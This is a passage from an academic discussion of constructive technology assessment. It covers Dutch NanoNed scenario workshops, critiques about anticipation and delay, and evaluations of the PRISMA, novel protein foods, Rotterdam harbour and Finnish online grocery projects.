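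The technology does best in the scenario "Thresholds are passed". Some researchers and industrialists set up joint platforms and persuade critical campaign groups to join, arguing that this is their chance to influence the packaging. Firms hope that the groups' presence will make future products more legitimate. Government agencies add their support, and suppliers of pharmaceutical packaging join once the results look promising, which makes larger-scale production possible. Campaign groups have to decide whether influence over the design is worth lending their reputation to the product, and firms used to secrecy have to decide how much to tell critics and competitors to win the groups' support.

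Te Kulve and Rip expect that elements of all three could occur together. In *Emerging Technologies and Waiting Games* (2010), te Kulve had already described successive waves of initiatives in food packaging that left a patchwork of rules and practices.

The scenarios are less neutral than they may look, because the most cooperative one also produces the most nanotechnology, and participants could easily take it as the organisers' recommendation. Promoters of nanotechnology saw the waiting game as a problem and wanted to end it, but some campaign groups thought waiting was the right policy and called for a moratorium on products containing nanoparticles until somebody had shown they were safe. Te Kulve and Rip accept that an organiser who helps to end the waiting has a responsibility to raise issues such as the disposal of the packaging. They also suggest that organisers include themselves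 and their own strategies in the scenarios, so that participants can challenge them.

Van Merkerk gave more of this work to the participants. He sent them two short documents on the history and science of lab-on-a-chip devices, so that a doctor or insurer would not start too far behind an engineer. He then interviewed each participant and helped them construct their own scenario with technical, economic, political and socio-cultural elements, focusing on how these affected one another. This method captures what participants expect, and the differences between their scenarios give them something to discuss. However, an analyst writing the scenarios is more likely to include developments that the participants have not thought of.

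Scenarios keep a discussion specific, whoever writes them. When asked a general question, such as whether nanotechnology is good for society, participants tend to repeat positions they already hold. They have to think harder when asked what a retailer would do after a regulator has acted and two suppliers have left the market.

### Choosing the participants

The organiser uses the diagnosis to decide whom to invite. For food packaging, te Kulve and Rip list material suppliers, brand owners, research institutes, regulators and campaign groups, but they consider retailers especially important because retailers control access to the market. The scenarios can help the organiser identify participants missed in the diagnosis. Pharmaceutical packaging suppliers had no obvious place in a discussion of food until te Kulve considered how the food and health sectors were converging. Van Merkerk kept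 inviting people during his project. After several interviewees mentioned that biotechnology companies might use lab-on-a-chip devices for medical applications, he invited some of those companies.

NanoNed's organisers looked for participants whose decisions could affect the technology. Te Kulve and Rip contrast this with British projects that engaged the public on nanotechnology in the mid-2000s. An evaluation published in 2007 found that those projects improved understanding between scientists and the public but had no clear links to policy decisions. Te Kulve and Rip attribute this partly to having too few participants who could act on the outcome. NanoNed's approach reduces that problem but mostly leaves out ordinary citizens, as CTA's democratic critics would point out.

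A group with the wrong mix can also mislead its members. According to Delta, the magazine of Delft University of Technology, Alireza Parandian, another of the programme's doctoral researchers, argued that a workshop should be a microcosm of the world outside. If the sceptical retailer is missing, the others may leave believing that the packaging faces fewer obstacles than it does. But no small group can reproduce a whole sector, and the organiser's diagnosis determines which parts are represented.

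### The workshop

A workshop lets participants consider a change of strategy before committing to it. A packaging firm can say that it might accept stricter rules, hear how a regulator and a competitor respond, and still change its mind afterwards. Participants also discuss the scenarios together instead of only reading them in an expert report. They can correct any that they think misrepresent them and look for new links between organisations that have so far worked separately.

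Van Merkerk held four half-day workshops with fifty participants in all. Each began with two rounds of discussion based on the scenarios. The participants then suggested products, each combining an application with a market or a place of use, such as a test that general practitioners could use to measure a protein associated with heart attacks. Finally, they scored the suggestions for desirability and feasibility and discussed the results. They used linked computers for the voting and brainstorming, which gave quieter people an equal opportunity to contribute. Van Merkerk did not ask them to reach a consensus.

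He also used the workshops to compare methods. Two consisted almost entirely of scientists and companies, while the other two also included health care professionals, an insurer, policy makers and a venture capitalist. Within each pair, one group heard participants present their scenarios and the other chose from a list of issues on which the scenarios differed most. The design was unusually careful for CTA, but there was only one workshop of each type, so a talkative or stubborn participant could have had as much effect as the format.

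Organisers cannot remove differences in power by inviting everyone to the same discussion. Michiel van Oudheusden, who studied a similar exercise in Flanders, argued that the outcome may reflect the views of dominant participants. Te Kulve and Rip reply that dominance occurs in any discussion, and that scenarios can help by making dependencies visible and letting participants explore conflicts. This seems right but incomplete, because a small supplier may learn how much it depends on a supermarket chain and still be no more willing to contradict the chain's representative.

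The NanoNed researchers organised almost twenty workshops, on subjects that included food packaging, drug delivery and flexible electronics. They later concluded that the less successful ones had suffered because little was at stake. Participants with no decision to make could discuss a scenario and then forget it. This is the organisers' own judgement, and low stakes may not explain every disappointing workshop, but they are a problem for CTA because it tries to intervene early, when many firms and regulators do not yet have much to lose. Te Kulve and Rip say that their methods for understanding a field are best suited to the middle of a technology's development, when people have begun to form plans but can still change them.

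The workshops also gave the researchers a way to study the field. In *Anticipatory Interventions and the Co-Evolution of Nanotechnology and Society*, te Kulve calls interventions "windows on the world" because they let him watch how organisations were dealing with the technology. He found waiting games in drug delivery as well as food packaging. He was also struck that people considered broader social aspects than their position in the sector would suggest. This qualifies the distinction between enactors and comparative selectors, which describes a tendency. By the time te Kulve studied nanotechnology, its developers had already been told for several years to consider society.

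### Follow-up interviews

Van Merkerk asked workshop participants to complete a questionnaire at the end of the afternoon, but for his evaluation he relied mainly on a telephone interview with each of them two months later. He chose the delay so that the enthusiasm people often feel after a good workshop would have worn off and participants could judge whether anything had changed in their work.

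The interviewer asked participants whether they had started new projects or collaborations, or now took more people and issues into account. Participants also reread their own scenario before the interview and said what they would change. Van Merkerk recorded knowledge, opinions and action separately because a scientist might, for instance, learn about a hospital's needs without changing the research. The interviewer repeatedly asked for examples and asked whether the workshop had caused the change, partly to get beyond socially acceptable answers.

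Without follow-up interviews, an organiser knows only what people said at the workshop. But even careful interviews depend on people's memories and their explanations of their own behaviour. Two months of ordinary work also influenced the participants, and it is hard for anyone to tell whether an idea came from the workshop or from a conference a week later. Van Merkerk's comparison could help show whether one workshop format worked better than another, but not what the participants would have done without a workshop, because all fifty had attended one.

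### Nordmann's objection to anticipation

A more basic doubt is whether anyone knows enough about the future to write a useful scenario. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann, in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, does not object to preparation. Firefighters train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power plant, and learner drivers are right to expect a child to follow a ball into the street. But he says these events belong to the future only in a trivial sense. Versions of them have happened before, so people prepare for them using knowledge of the present world.

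Promoters of new technologies often describe a different kind of future, in which some new capability has changed how people live. Nordmann's example is a machine that can read minds. To assess its effects on privacy, an analyst would have to know about scientific breakthroughs that have not occurred and how society will have developed by then. The people living with the machine would also have different experiences and values, so judging it on their behalf would be paternalistic. Nordmann concludes that the task is incoherent and that attempting it distracts people from the present. He points out that fracking, an old idea, took assessors by surprise while they were looking for future energy technologies.

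He would rather treat scenarios as proposals. If an organiser presents a scenario as a possible future, participants can do little except prepare for it or try to prevent it. If the scenario only describes another way to live, they can say whether they want it without first deciding whether it is likely.

Much of this applies more to other forms of assessment than to CTA. Nordmann counts CTA among the approaches that keep pace with technology in "real time", and he says that his criticism is compatible with several of these. He and Rip had made the complaint about speculative ethics together in 2009. But his warning does extend to sociotechnical scenarios when people use them as images of the future. He also considers it hubris to believe that assessors can solve the Collingridge dilemma by finding the right moment to intervene. *Tailoring CTA for emerging technologies*, a journal article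 on the approach van Merkerk used, comes close to that view when it presents scenarios as a way to "bypass" the dilemma.

The NanoNed researchers started their scenarios from dependencies that exist now, which already make some developments easier than others. An analyst can study these without knowing how things will end, and this was the researchers' answer to the general complaint that nobody can predict the effects of a technology. A scenario can also be useful without being correct. A regulator who reads that small firms will abandon food packaging might simplify the rules, and if the firms then stay, the scenario was wrong because the regulator acted on it. Grunwald similarly argues in *Shaping the present by creating and reflecting futures* that people can intervene only in the present, and he regards pictures of the future as aids to choosing what to do now.

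This answer is convincing for food packaging. The retailers, regulators and campaign groups in te Kulve's scenarios are recognisable from the time and have familiar interests, so preparing for their reactions is fairly similar to what the firefighters do. The answer is less convincing for a scenario set decades ahead or one that depends on an invention nobody has made. A scenario can also be useful without predicting the future correctly, but only if it is based on an accurate diagnosis of the present. If retailers had less power than te Kulve thought, his participants were preparing for the wrong negotiation.

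The three scenarios differ mainly in how far nanotechnology gets into food packaging and who helps it get there. They leave open whether people want it at all, or whether a simpler way of keeping food fresh would do. Under Nordmann's alternative, participants would treat the scenarios as proposals and could ask that question. A comparative selector might well raise it in a workshop, but only if the organiser has invited one who is prepared to reject the technology.

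## How much time it takes, and whether that is an objection

People who complain that constructive technology assessment (CTA) takes too long may have any of three things in mind. An analyst spends months or years getting to know a field before the first workshop. Participants give up working hours for interviews and meetings. A firm that waits for the outcome may launch its product later. Different people bear these burdens. In NanoNed, the research programme paid the analysts, the participants' employers went without them for an afternoon, and any delay would have affected firms and their future customers. An exercise can therefore take up much of an analyst's time without taking much of anyone else's or delaying a product.

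### Two exercises in figures

The most detailed figures come from van Merkerk's assessment of lab-on-a-chip devices for medical diagnosis. *Anticipating Market Introduction of Nanotechnology-Enabled Drug Delivery Systems* (te Kulve, 2014) describes a smaller exercise on tiny carriers that take a drug to a particular part of the body, and gives far fewer figures.

| | Lab-on-a-chip devices | Drug delivery |
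|---|---|---|
| Duration | May 2005 to February 2006 | No figure |
| Background interviews | About 20 | No figure |
| Scenarios | 54, each from an interview of one to two hours | 3, written by the analyst |
| Briefing for participants | Two texts of three pages each | One document, a week ahead |
| Workshops | 4, each lasting an afternoon | 1, lasting half a day |
| Participants | 50 | No figure |
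| Staff at a workshop | Facilitator, observer and technician | A moderator; no total |
| Follow-up | Telephone interviews with all 50 | Interviews; no figure |

Interviewing must have taken up much of the analyst's time in the lab-on-a-chip project. The 54 scenario interviews took between 54 and 108 hours, not counting travel or writing up. Preparing and evaluating four afternoons of discussion took more than 120 interviews, including the background interviews and follow-up calls. Van Merkerk also set up a website where participants could read each other's anonymized scenarios, and rehearsed the workshop with colleagues playing the participants. For two of the workshops, he went through all the scenarios to find the issues on which people differed most.

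Some of this work served his doctoral research more than the assessment. He recorded the workshops and coded the transcripts to compare formats, and an organiser advising a ministry could skip both steps. He also had help from Douglas Robinson, who worked on the background study with him.

No comparable tally exists of the analysts' working hours, or of what either exercise cost. The dates of the NanoNed theses give only an upper limit on the time spent. The CTA projects began in 2004, and the resulting theses run from van Merkerk's in 2007 to Parandian's *Constructive TA of newly emerging technologies* (2012). Robinson moved about in the Frontiers network for several years. But these researchers were also developing theory and writing for journals, and their fieldwork supported several activities. Preparation clearly took months and sometimes years, but this does not show how many weeks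 a single workshop required.

The participants' share was much smaller. Van Merkerk told people in advance that the whole project, including the interviews, would take no more than a day of their time. The workshop took up the largest part of that. The one on 1 February 2006, for example, had thirteen participants and ran from half past twelve until just before five. For all fifty participants, the total was at most fifty working days, or about ten weeks of one person's time. Ninety per cent of the people he invited attended. He suggests several reasons, among them the clear limit on their time, the analyst's earlier visit, curiosity about other people's scenarios and an afternoon away from work, but he cannot tell which mattered.

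For some people even half a day was too much. Two industry associations helped Te Kulve organise the drug delivery workshop, but no clinicians or large pharmaceutical companies came. Some clinicians were interested but too busy, while others doubted that nanotechnology had much to offer. The companies gave the workshop low priority and were cautious about discussing their research. When a government participant asked whether large companies really needed clinical studies before they would invest, researchers and smaller firms had to answer for them. Those who stayed away included the people whose decisions mattered most. A shorter workshop might have attracted some of the busy clinicians, but it would not have attracted those who doubted the technology's value.

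Neither researcher reports that a workshop delayed a product's launch. This is weak evidence that CTA causes no delay, because neither set out to measure delay and many of the products discussed were still far from the market.

### Floridi and Strait's evaluation

Floridi and Strait (2020) make the best-argued version of the complaint in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, and delay is central to it. They review six families of methods for anticipating the ethical problems of new products and ask how well each would suit a technology company. They put CTA in the same family as real-time technology assessment, and credit both with offering the clearest way for different voices to be heard while a technology is developed and applied.

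They also conclude that companies have good reasons to avoid these methods. The process takes a lot of resources to sustain and "can radically slow down the launch process". It also makes proprietary information hard to keep secret, which can spoil the launch. They present this as a trade-off in which a company gives up speed and secrecy so that the public can understand the ethical issues better and be more involved in them.

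Despite this criticism, they say technology assessment tends to work extremely well when governments or whole industries use it to plan how to introduce a technology. They also think it works well for building ethical principles into products, but less well for identifying which ethical problems a new technology will raise.

Floridi and Strait do not think slowness is unique to CTA. They make a similar complaint about ethical technology assessment, in which developers keep up a dialogue based on a checklist of nine ethical concerns, and about anticipatory technology ethics, which examines a technology, the products made from it and their uses. Companies want to release products quickly, especially when they hope to be first, and Floridi and Strait believe that no effective method can fully overcome this. On that view, careful foresight of any kind conflicts with the incentives of a competitive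 market.

Their evidence is a literature review, most of which dates from early 2018. They did not time an exercise or compare the launch dates of firms that had and had not used CTA, so "radically" is their judgement. It is plausible for the kind of CTA they describe, in which citizens and other stakeholders join a continuing series of focus groups and interviews from the beginning. A company that held back every new version until such a group had discussed it would certainly lose time. But van Merkerk's participants attended one workshop each, and no firm had to wait for the results.

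The point about secrecy is harder to answer. Te Kulve suggests holding workshops under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but forbids them to reveal who said it. This may help people give their opinions freely, but it does little for a company with a trade secret, since a competitor at the same table would be allowed to use the information. Such a company might well refuse to attend even a short workshop.

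### Does the argument hold?

Floridi and Strait's criticism can be extended into a general argument that CTA is unsuitable for fast-moving firms. A sound assessment needs long preparation and repeated participation, but developers make their decisions before it can be completed. If organisers shorten the exercise to keep up, they lose the preparation and participation that make it work.

The claim about preparation is largely true of the NanoNed approach, which relies on fieldwork. But the analyst doesn't have to start from nothing each time. Van Merkerk used one round of fieldwork for four workshops, and sent every participant a report on all of them. Fieldwork in one field may not help with another, however. Te Kulve chose food packaging and drug delivery for his thesis because they contrasted, and knowing what supermarkets want would have told him little about hospitals. Fieldwork also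 goes out of date. Floridi and Strait conclude that ethical foresight tends to fail as a one-off event because conditions keep changing. An analyst who stays in a field can update earlier fieldwork, which should take less time than starting again, but this requires continued funding.

It is less clear how much participation a sound exercise needs. Schot wants anticipation to be a regular activity, but the same people need not attend every time. In a Dutch project on protein foods that might replace meat, representatives of firms, universities, supermarkets, consumers, environmental groups and ministries met three times. Van Merkerk asked much less of his participants. Two months later, most of them said they now took more people and issues into account, but hardly any had started anything new.

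A longer workshop might not have changed that. One scientist told van Merkerk that his projects were already running and that he could make changes only when new ones began. A few of the participants who did act had met fellow participants again at other events and talked about the workshop there. These are only a few cases, but they suggest that a short second meeting, held when people are choosing their next projects, could achieve more than a longer first one.

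Whether developers decide too quickly for CTA depends on the industry. Drug delivery was moving slowly. Researchers had worked on some of the carriers since the 1960s, and by the time of the workshop large companies were waiting for clinical evidence that researchers could not easily produce without the companies' money. A ten-month assessment would hardly delay such a field.

Public works also move slowly. In 1996 the Dutch cabinet set aside a year for public debate on whether Rotterdam needed a new harbour, before the normal planning procedure began. According to Schot, the body running the debate concluded that the port would be about 1,000 hectares short by 2018. Environmental and other non-governmental organisations disputed the figure. Both sides were arguing about land use more than twenty years ahead, so a year of discussion added relatively little time.

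Software is the hardest case, because a company may change a product many times while an analyst is still arranging interviews, and workshop participants could end up discussing a version that no longer exists. Yet even a fast company makes some lasting decisions. Floridi and Strait mention a smartphone app that uses health data to diagnose medical conditions. Its developer might alter the screens every week, but the choice to build a business on health data would shape the product for years. An assessment could address that choice once and ignore the weekly changes. This would not help a start-up that must make the choice next month and has never spoken to an analyst.

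The harm done by shortening an exercise depends on what the organiser cuts. Leaving out van Merkerk's transcripts would have harmed his thesis but not his workshops. Cutting the fieldwork is riskier, because the scenarios depend on it. Organisers in a hurry may also leave out outsiders. In the Dutch Sustainable Technology Programme, which began in 1993, managers felt under pressure to produce concrete options that would attract money from business, and most of the projects included no users or citizens. Schot, who advised the programme occasionally, adds that these managers had no training in CTA and believed in technical solutions anyway. The pressure therefore explains only part of why users and citizens were missing, and an organiser who plans a short format from the start may be able to keep both the fieldwork and the outsiders.

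The argument therefore applies to a narrower group than "fast-moving firms". CTA is a poor choice for a single company that commissions one from scratch for a product it plans to launch within months. The same company could still benefit from an assessment of its whole industry, paid for by a trade association or a government agency and begun before anyone had a launch date. This agrees with Floridi and Strait's judgement about industry-wide planning. But an industry-wide assessment will cover any one product in less detail, and no particular firm has to act on it.

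Even a general discussion can be useful to a firm. One participant in te Kulve's workshop worked for a supplier of drug delivery systems and considered the safety of the final product to be his customers' responsibility. He asked whether researchers already trace where conventional drugs go in the body and, if so, why doing the same for nanoparticles would be a problem. He said afterwards that the answers helped his firm judge its sales forecasts, since uncertainty about safety could delay his customers' products and therefore his own sales. Another participant said that people seldom discussed the sector's large problems because they were busy with daily business. For the supplier, the half-day was probably worthwhile, even though the workshop did not speed up the technology.

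### What the delay is worth

An assessment need not delay a product. Firms can follow Jelsma and Rip's advice to study social effects on a separate track alongside product development. A delay then occurs only if the firm makes a decision wait for the results or changes the design because of them. In the second case, the extra time goes into improving the product, provided that the change was a good one. But managers can easily ignore an assessment that cannot delay anything, so a firm that wants the study to influence its decisions has to accept that the product may sometimes be late.

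Defenders of CTA also reply that critics should compare its cost with the cost of correcting a technology once it is entrenched. Van Merkerk, for example, thinks developers of genetically modified foods began to deal with society too late, and argues that there was still time with nanotechnology. The reply is sound in principle, but nobody has the numbers to apply it. Suppose an assessment costs €200,000 and correcting the product later would cost €20 million. The assessment pays for itself if it lowers the chance of needing the correction by more than one percentage point. If it also delays the launch, at a cost of €800,000, it has to lower the chance by more than five points. These figures are invented, and the reduction in risk would be the hardest to estimate. Nobody knows whether earlier workshops on genetically modified foods would have changed the firms' plans or their opponents' minds.

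The calculation also depends on who bears the losses. A company pays for the assessment and the delay, but much of the harm from a bad product may fall on its customers, its neighbours or the taxpayer. An assessment can therefore be worthwhile for society but not for the company. This explains companies' reluctance better than impatience does, and it is a reason to fund at least part of the work publicly.

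The 1987 proposal to reserve at least 1% of Dutch technology subsidies for assessment would have supplied such money. Analysts could have started their fieldwork when the programme began, before firms were pressing for decisions, and kept it up to date for as long as the subsidies lasted. NanoNed later did something similar by building technology assessment into its research programme. But the fixed share would mainly have covered the analysts' costs, and it offered nothing specific to a clinician who could not spare an afternoon or a firm that feared losing its lead.

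One per cent is also a share of a budget, not an estimate of what an assessment costs. The minimum would have been 500,000 guilders in a programme of 50 million, but only 10,000 in a programme of 1 million, which could hardly have paid for more than 120 interviews. Small programmes would have had to pool their money or rely on other people's fieldwork. The scheme would not have covered companies that develop products entirely with their own money, and these may include many of the firms in the greatest hurry.

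## What four projects produced

The other complaint about constructive technology assessment (CTA) is that its results rarely reach beyond the individual project. Three Dutch projects and a Finnish one, carried out between 1988 and 2002, help to test this. They dealt with factory waste, meat substitutes, a harbour and online grocery shopping. All four produced results, but whether any produced a wider solution depends on what the critic hoped for.

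### Four meanings of a wider solution

A wider solution does more than make small changes to one product, or it affects people who did not take part. The most obvious kind is a substantial change in design. A factory that stops using a toxic solvent has changed its process more than one that puts a lid on the tank. A critic might instead look for a method or finding that people can use in other cases without repeating the whole exercise. Changes in institutions or policy can reach further still, because a ministry that starts to subsidise different technologies affects firms that have never heard of the project. Participants may also come to question existing wants and requirements, which is called second-order learning.

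A project may produce some of these results without the others. For example, thousands of firms might copy a trivial improvement, or a workshop might lead a dozen people to rethink how a city gets its food without changing what shops sell. Second-order learning is the easiest of the four to lose, since it may last only as long as the participants remember it.

Any of these things could have happened without the project. Dutch firms around 1990 faced growing environmental regulation anyway, so an evaluator needs some idea of what they would have done on their own. It also helps if the evaluator did not run the project.

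### PRISMA and cleaner production

PRISMA ran from 1988 to 1991 in ten organisations around Amsterdam and Rotterdam, which worked in chemicals, food processing, galvanising, metalworking and municipal public transport. Most firms at the time dealt with pollution by treating waste they had already produced. Researchers from Erasmus University Rotterdam and the University of Amsterdam helped these organisations look for ways to avoid producing waste, using a method the researchers had adapted from a US Environmental Protection Agency manual. A team in each organisation collected data on materials and waste, listed possible measures, checked whether they were technically and economically feasible, and drew up a plan to carry out the best ones.

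Baas (2005), in *Cleaner Production and Industrial Ecology*, gives an example from STIMULAR, a Rotterdam project that took the approach to smaller firms. The manager of a twelve-person company that maintained sea containers found that his staff threw away eighty pairs of gloves a week, although only the right-hand gloves were dirty, so he found a supplier who would sell him just the right-hand ones. He also learned that only about a quarter of the paint ended up on the containers. Half of the paint was solvent, and roughly 200 tonnes of it evaporated each year. The paint manufacturer at first considered water-based paint premature, but six months later the supplier offered one of the same quality at the same price, and the company switched to it.

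Buying single gloves was a small adjustment. Changing the paint was more substantial, because it dealt with the main source of the company's air pollution and may have helped create a market for the new product. But the company went on doing the same work in much the same way.

PRISMA increasingly concentrated on numerous small measures that firms could adopt easily. Schot reports that some firms began to consider the environment in their designs, measured their environmental effects more regularly, and came to see prevention as a business opportunity. They did not develop more radical designs, which would have involved talking to environmental groups and users.

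PRISMA did much better at producing results that others could use. The researchers presented their findings to the Dutch parliament, and provinces such as Noord-Holland and Zuid-Holland set up teams to promote prevention. A European programme spread the method to other countries, and the United Nations Industrial Development Organization invited the two universities to design training for its new cleaner production centres. According to Baas, people in the Netherlands began to use "PRISMA" as a general name for the approach, much as they use "aspirin" for a medicine. Schot says the project also influenced the ministries responsible for clean technology, which shifted their emphasis from treating waste to preventing it.

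The projects showed little sign of second-order learning. The method allowed firms to reconsider their aims, but Baas found that in practice the assessments ended with a plan, and firms that had merely put up with the project then went back to normal. Some managers did learn to see the problem differently. They stopped asking how to treat waste and started asking why the factory produced it, which was probably the most valuable thing they learned. However, they were still looking for a cleaner and cheaper way to make the same product, and nobody had asked them to consider whether customers needed it.

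Both accounts of PRISMA come from people close to it or rely on them. Schot draws on a chapter by Dieleman and de Hoo, who helped write up the project and its method, and Baas wrote his thesis at one of the universities that ran it. Neither account compares the ten organisations with similar ones that did not take part.

Such a comparison does exist for later projects, most of which used the PRISMA method. The Dutch environment ministry commissioned it from the University of Twente, and *Pollution prevention projects in the Netherlands* (de Bruijn, Coenen and Lulofs, 1996) reports the results. The researchers studied 44 firms in 24 projects and a control group of firms that had not participated, and matched 15 pairs by size and industry.

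On average, participating firms received 23 proposals for reducing waste and emissions and had carried out seven, while firms in the control group had come up with three and carried out two. Because advisers had been hired to make proposals, the difference in measures carried out is more impressive than the difference in proposals. Three-quarters of the respondents credited the project with a large part of the proposals. The projects cost an average of 43,000 guilders per firm, or more than thirty days of an adviser's time, which most of the committee supervising the study considered rather high.

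About half of the measures changed products or technical processes, and the rest improved housekeeping. So the description of PRISMA as a collection of small, easy measures does not fit all the work that followed it. Still, a technical change can be minor, and firms mostly chose measures that were feasible and made business sense. Only one chose mainly on environmental grounds.

The comparison has other limits. De Bruijn and colleagues matched firms by size and industry but not by their interest in the environment. Participants were often already a little ahead in environmental management, so they might have done more than the control firms even without a project. The evaluators also could not determine how much pollution the measures prevented, so a firm that carried out two important measures may have achieved more than one that carried out seven trivial ones.

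Even so, this is the best evidence from any of the four cases about what would have happened otherwise. But it comes from projects that did little to broaden design. Firms looked for measures mainly with their own staff and outside advisers, and gave users and critics of the product no regular role. The figures suggest that expert help and attention can get a firm to prevent more waste, but they don't show whether involving users or critics leads to better designs.

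### Novel protein foods

The novel protein foods project did involve outsiders. It was part of the Dutch Sustainable Technology Programme, which looked for much cleaner ways to meet people's needs decades ahead. The project's organisers asked whether foods made from plants or microbes could replace much of the meat people ate. They envisaged that these foods might replace 40 per cent of Dutch meat consumption by 2035, with a twentieth of pork's environmental burden.

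Researchers began with fifteen broad combinations of protein sources and technologies, including algae and meat grown from animal tissue. They later analysed seven products in detail. They concluded that these products would burden the environment ten to thirty times less than pork and could appeal to both consumers and producers, although firms would need to do much new research to make them.

During this work, the outsiders met three times with firms and researchers to discuss the future use of the foods. The organisers used Future Images for Consumers, a method derived from CTA. Participants explained how they imagined people would use the products and negotiated over taste, values and the likely first reactions of consumers. They agreed on minimum standards for new meat substitutes and issued a closing statement that also recorded their disagreements.

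Accounts differ on how much this influenced the research. Schot says it helped redirect the work once it became clear that the developers had paid too little attention to taste and texture. Quist (2007), in *Backcasting for a sustainable future*, considers the participants' influence fairly low, because the project team was more concerned with gaining their commitment than with using their comments. These accounts are compatible, because a developer who wants to sell a meat substitute has good reason to listen to advice about texture, but the project had no room for some participants' wish to discuss eating less meat or shrinking the meat industry.

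Schot and Quist disagree more clearly about second-order learning. Schot saw none. Participants reconsidered some of their assumptions, but they never discussed food values, and they treated the way people used food as fixed. Quist reports several examples of what he calls higher-order learning. Food technologists, who had mostly blamed farming for the environmental effects of food, began to see that processing mattered too. People in the project also began to treat the new proteins as ingredients for soups, pizzas and ready meals rather than as substitutes for a piece of meat.

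Much of this disagreement comes from the definitions. Quist counts a shift in how people see a problem or its solution as second-order learning, a looser test than Schot's. The ingredients idea doesn't meet Schot's standard, since it was a better way of getting consumers to accept the product. The technologists' new view of their own responsibility comes closer, and Schot's flat verdict seems a little harsh on them. But the obvious question for second-order learning in this project was why people want meat, and nobody pursued it.

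The project's clearest result was new research. Meat substitutes were not on the Dutch food research agenda in the early 1990s. From 1999 to 2004, a programme called Profetas brought together three universities and several research institutes to study a partial move from animal to plant protein. It consisted of fifteen doctoral and postdoctoral projects, cost about 3 million guilders, and used the green pea as its model crop. In 1997, the biotechnology company Gist-brocades, which DSM had just taken over, also started work with a research institute and the food company Boekos on an ingredient made from mould.

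Products were slower to follow. DSM postponed the launch of its ingredient at the end of 2004, after a price war between Dutch supermarkets had made meat very cheap. Boekos's new owner ended all the company's activities outside meat. The starch producer Avebe gave up its research on protein from grass and lucerne in 2002. The dairy company Campina did launch a meat substitute in 2005, with a €3 million marketing campaign, but Quist does not show that the project contributed to it. A decade after the research began, the project had contributed to designs that went well beyond small adjustments, but these were mostly research rather than products.

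Its influence on policy faded. The environment ministry promoted meat substitutes for several years and paid for studies, public events and talks with campaign groups. It then turned to other priorities, and in 2001 responsibility for food products passed to the agriculture ministry. Officials there came to believe that the government had done enough and could leave the matter to the market.

People did use some of the results elsewhere. Organisers of other projects in the Sustainable Technology Programme, such as one on chemistry, allowed more debate about strategy than this project had. Researchers at Wageningen later explored plant and microbial proteins as feed for farmed fish and veal calves, partly because consumers were hard to win over. CTA itself did not continue. Schot expected nobody to apply it to the later research on protein foods. Quist describes Profetas as essentially academic,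 although five companies joined at the start and some participants wanted more contact with outsiders.

Loeber evaluated the project soon after it ended, in *Illustratieproces Novel Protein Foods. Slotevaluatie; samenvattend rapport* (1997). Quist interviewed people from companies, research, government and campaign groups in 2004 and 2005, so his account covers an unusually long period. He had worked on the project himself, and Schot had advised the programme, so neither was an outsider.

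None of the four projects can be compared with a similar field that had no such project. The market for meat substitutes was already growing in the early 1990s, partly because of concern for animals and livestock epidemics, and small producers largely worked independently of the protein project. The project therefore deserves little credit for the growth in sales. It deserves more for the Profetas research programme. The chair of the Sustainable Technology Programme was one of the small group of scientists who suggested building on the project's results, and the project's manager later chaired the Profetas committee. It is hard to imagine the same programme without them, though Dutch scientists might well have taken up the subject later. RIVM, a Dutch government research institute, used novel protein foods to test ways of evaluating such long transitions and noted that no practical guide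 for doing so existed.

### The Rotterdam harbour

Schot treats the debate about extending Rotterdam's harbour as CTA in practice, though nobody designed it as such, because the government deliberately tried to broaden the design of a large public work. The government had recently pushed through the Betuwe line, a freight railway from Rotterdam to Germany, against public opposition, and critics had accused it of being out of touch. In 1996 it announced a year of debate, which it held before writing any plan. Usually it would have written a plan first and then held hearings on it.

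A separate organisation, VERM, ran the debate. Its staff consulted ministries, interest groups and members of the public through open discussions, workshops, telephone interviews, questionnaires and expert meetings. Proposals for extra land ranged from none to 2,000 hectares. Campaign groups argued that port companies were using their existing land inefficiently, because expanding was cheaper than cleaning up polluted sites.

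This argument is the best evidence of second-order learning in any of the Dutch cases. The participants discussed whether the port needed to grow as well as how to build the extension, and Schot says the controversy forced them to review their values and assumptions. It is less clear how many of them changed their minds. VERM saw general agreement on the shortage of land, but the campaign groups still rejected its estimate. People can examine an assumption and keep it, but Schot reports no record of the participants' views before and after.

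The debate also produced new ideas for transport that went well beyond changing the shape of a dock. VERM's final report mentioned ferries, passenger trains on the Betuwe line, bicycle buses to new nature areas in the dunes, and underground pipelines for goods. The government then decided to build the harbour, but added measures and studies to see whether some polluting activities could move elsewhere, and promised to examine some of the consequences in more detail. Schot does not say whether any of these transport proposals went ahead.

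The open procedure was a new way for the government to plan, and officials meant to learn from it for future public works. Schot thinks participants did learn how to organise such a process. That could have been useful in many other cases, but he names no later project that adopted the procedure.

In a survey of participants, 71 per cent said that citizens had little influence on the outcome. Many senior officials and industry representatives had stayed away from the open discussions and commented only after they ended. Participants also had no direct part in the final decision. The survey measured opinions, not actual influence, but the opinions matter in themselves here because the government had started the debate to make its decisions more legitimate.

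Schot based his assessment on research by Markus Popkema for a European project on public engagement. Schot claims that the additional measures and studies "would never have happened" without open planning. This is plausible, given how the government had handled the Betuwe line, but he offers no comparison to support it. Environmental groups could have demanded similar studies at ordinary hearings, and a government worried about its reputation might have agreed.

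### Online groceries in Finland

*Taming the Golem* (Heiskanen, 2005) describes a much smaller exercise, the first of its kind in Finland, which Heiskanen and her colleagues organised. The environment ministry helped fund it through a research programme on the sustainable information society. Online grocery shopping looked promising because one van could replace many car trips to the supermarket. But the benefit depended on having enough customers and efficient delivery routes, and nobody knew whether people would drive less.

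The organisers had to choose between working with a few people for a long time and working with many people briefly. They preferred a broad group and sent out 200 invitations. They held the meetings on two evenings in May 2002 so that consumers and campaigners could come after work. The 31 participants included researchers, officials, ordinary consumers, and representatives of retailers, technology companies, and environmental and consumer organisations. The two largest retail chains took part, but the most successful online retailer sent nobody, and the organisers had trouble attracting officials.

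The organisers had prepared a booklet on existing delivery systems, environmental studies, and social issues such as privacy and isolation. On the first evening, small groups discussed the opportunities, threats and uncertainties of online shopping. On the second, they developed scenarios for a better version of it. The aim was for supporters and critics of the technology to design something together, so that critics would have to propose alternatives and developers would have to listen.

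At the start, participants wrote down 101 topics they wanted to discuss. Twenty-nine were critical or sceptical, and only ten suggested an alternative to existing services. Participants sometimes saw the same proposal very differently. Some liked the idea of delivering straight from a warehouse because it would save energy and reduce waste, while others pictured immigrants working there in the gloom for the minimum wage.

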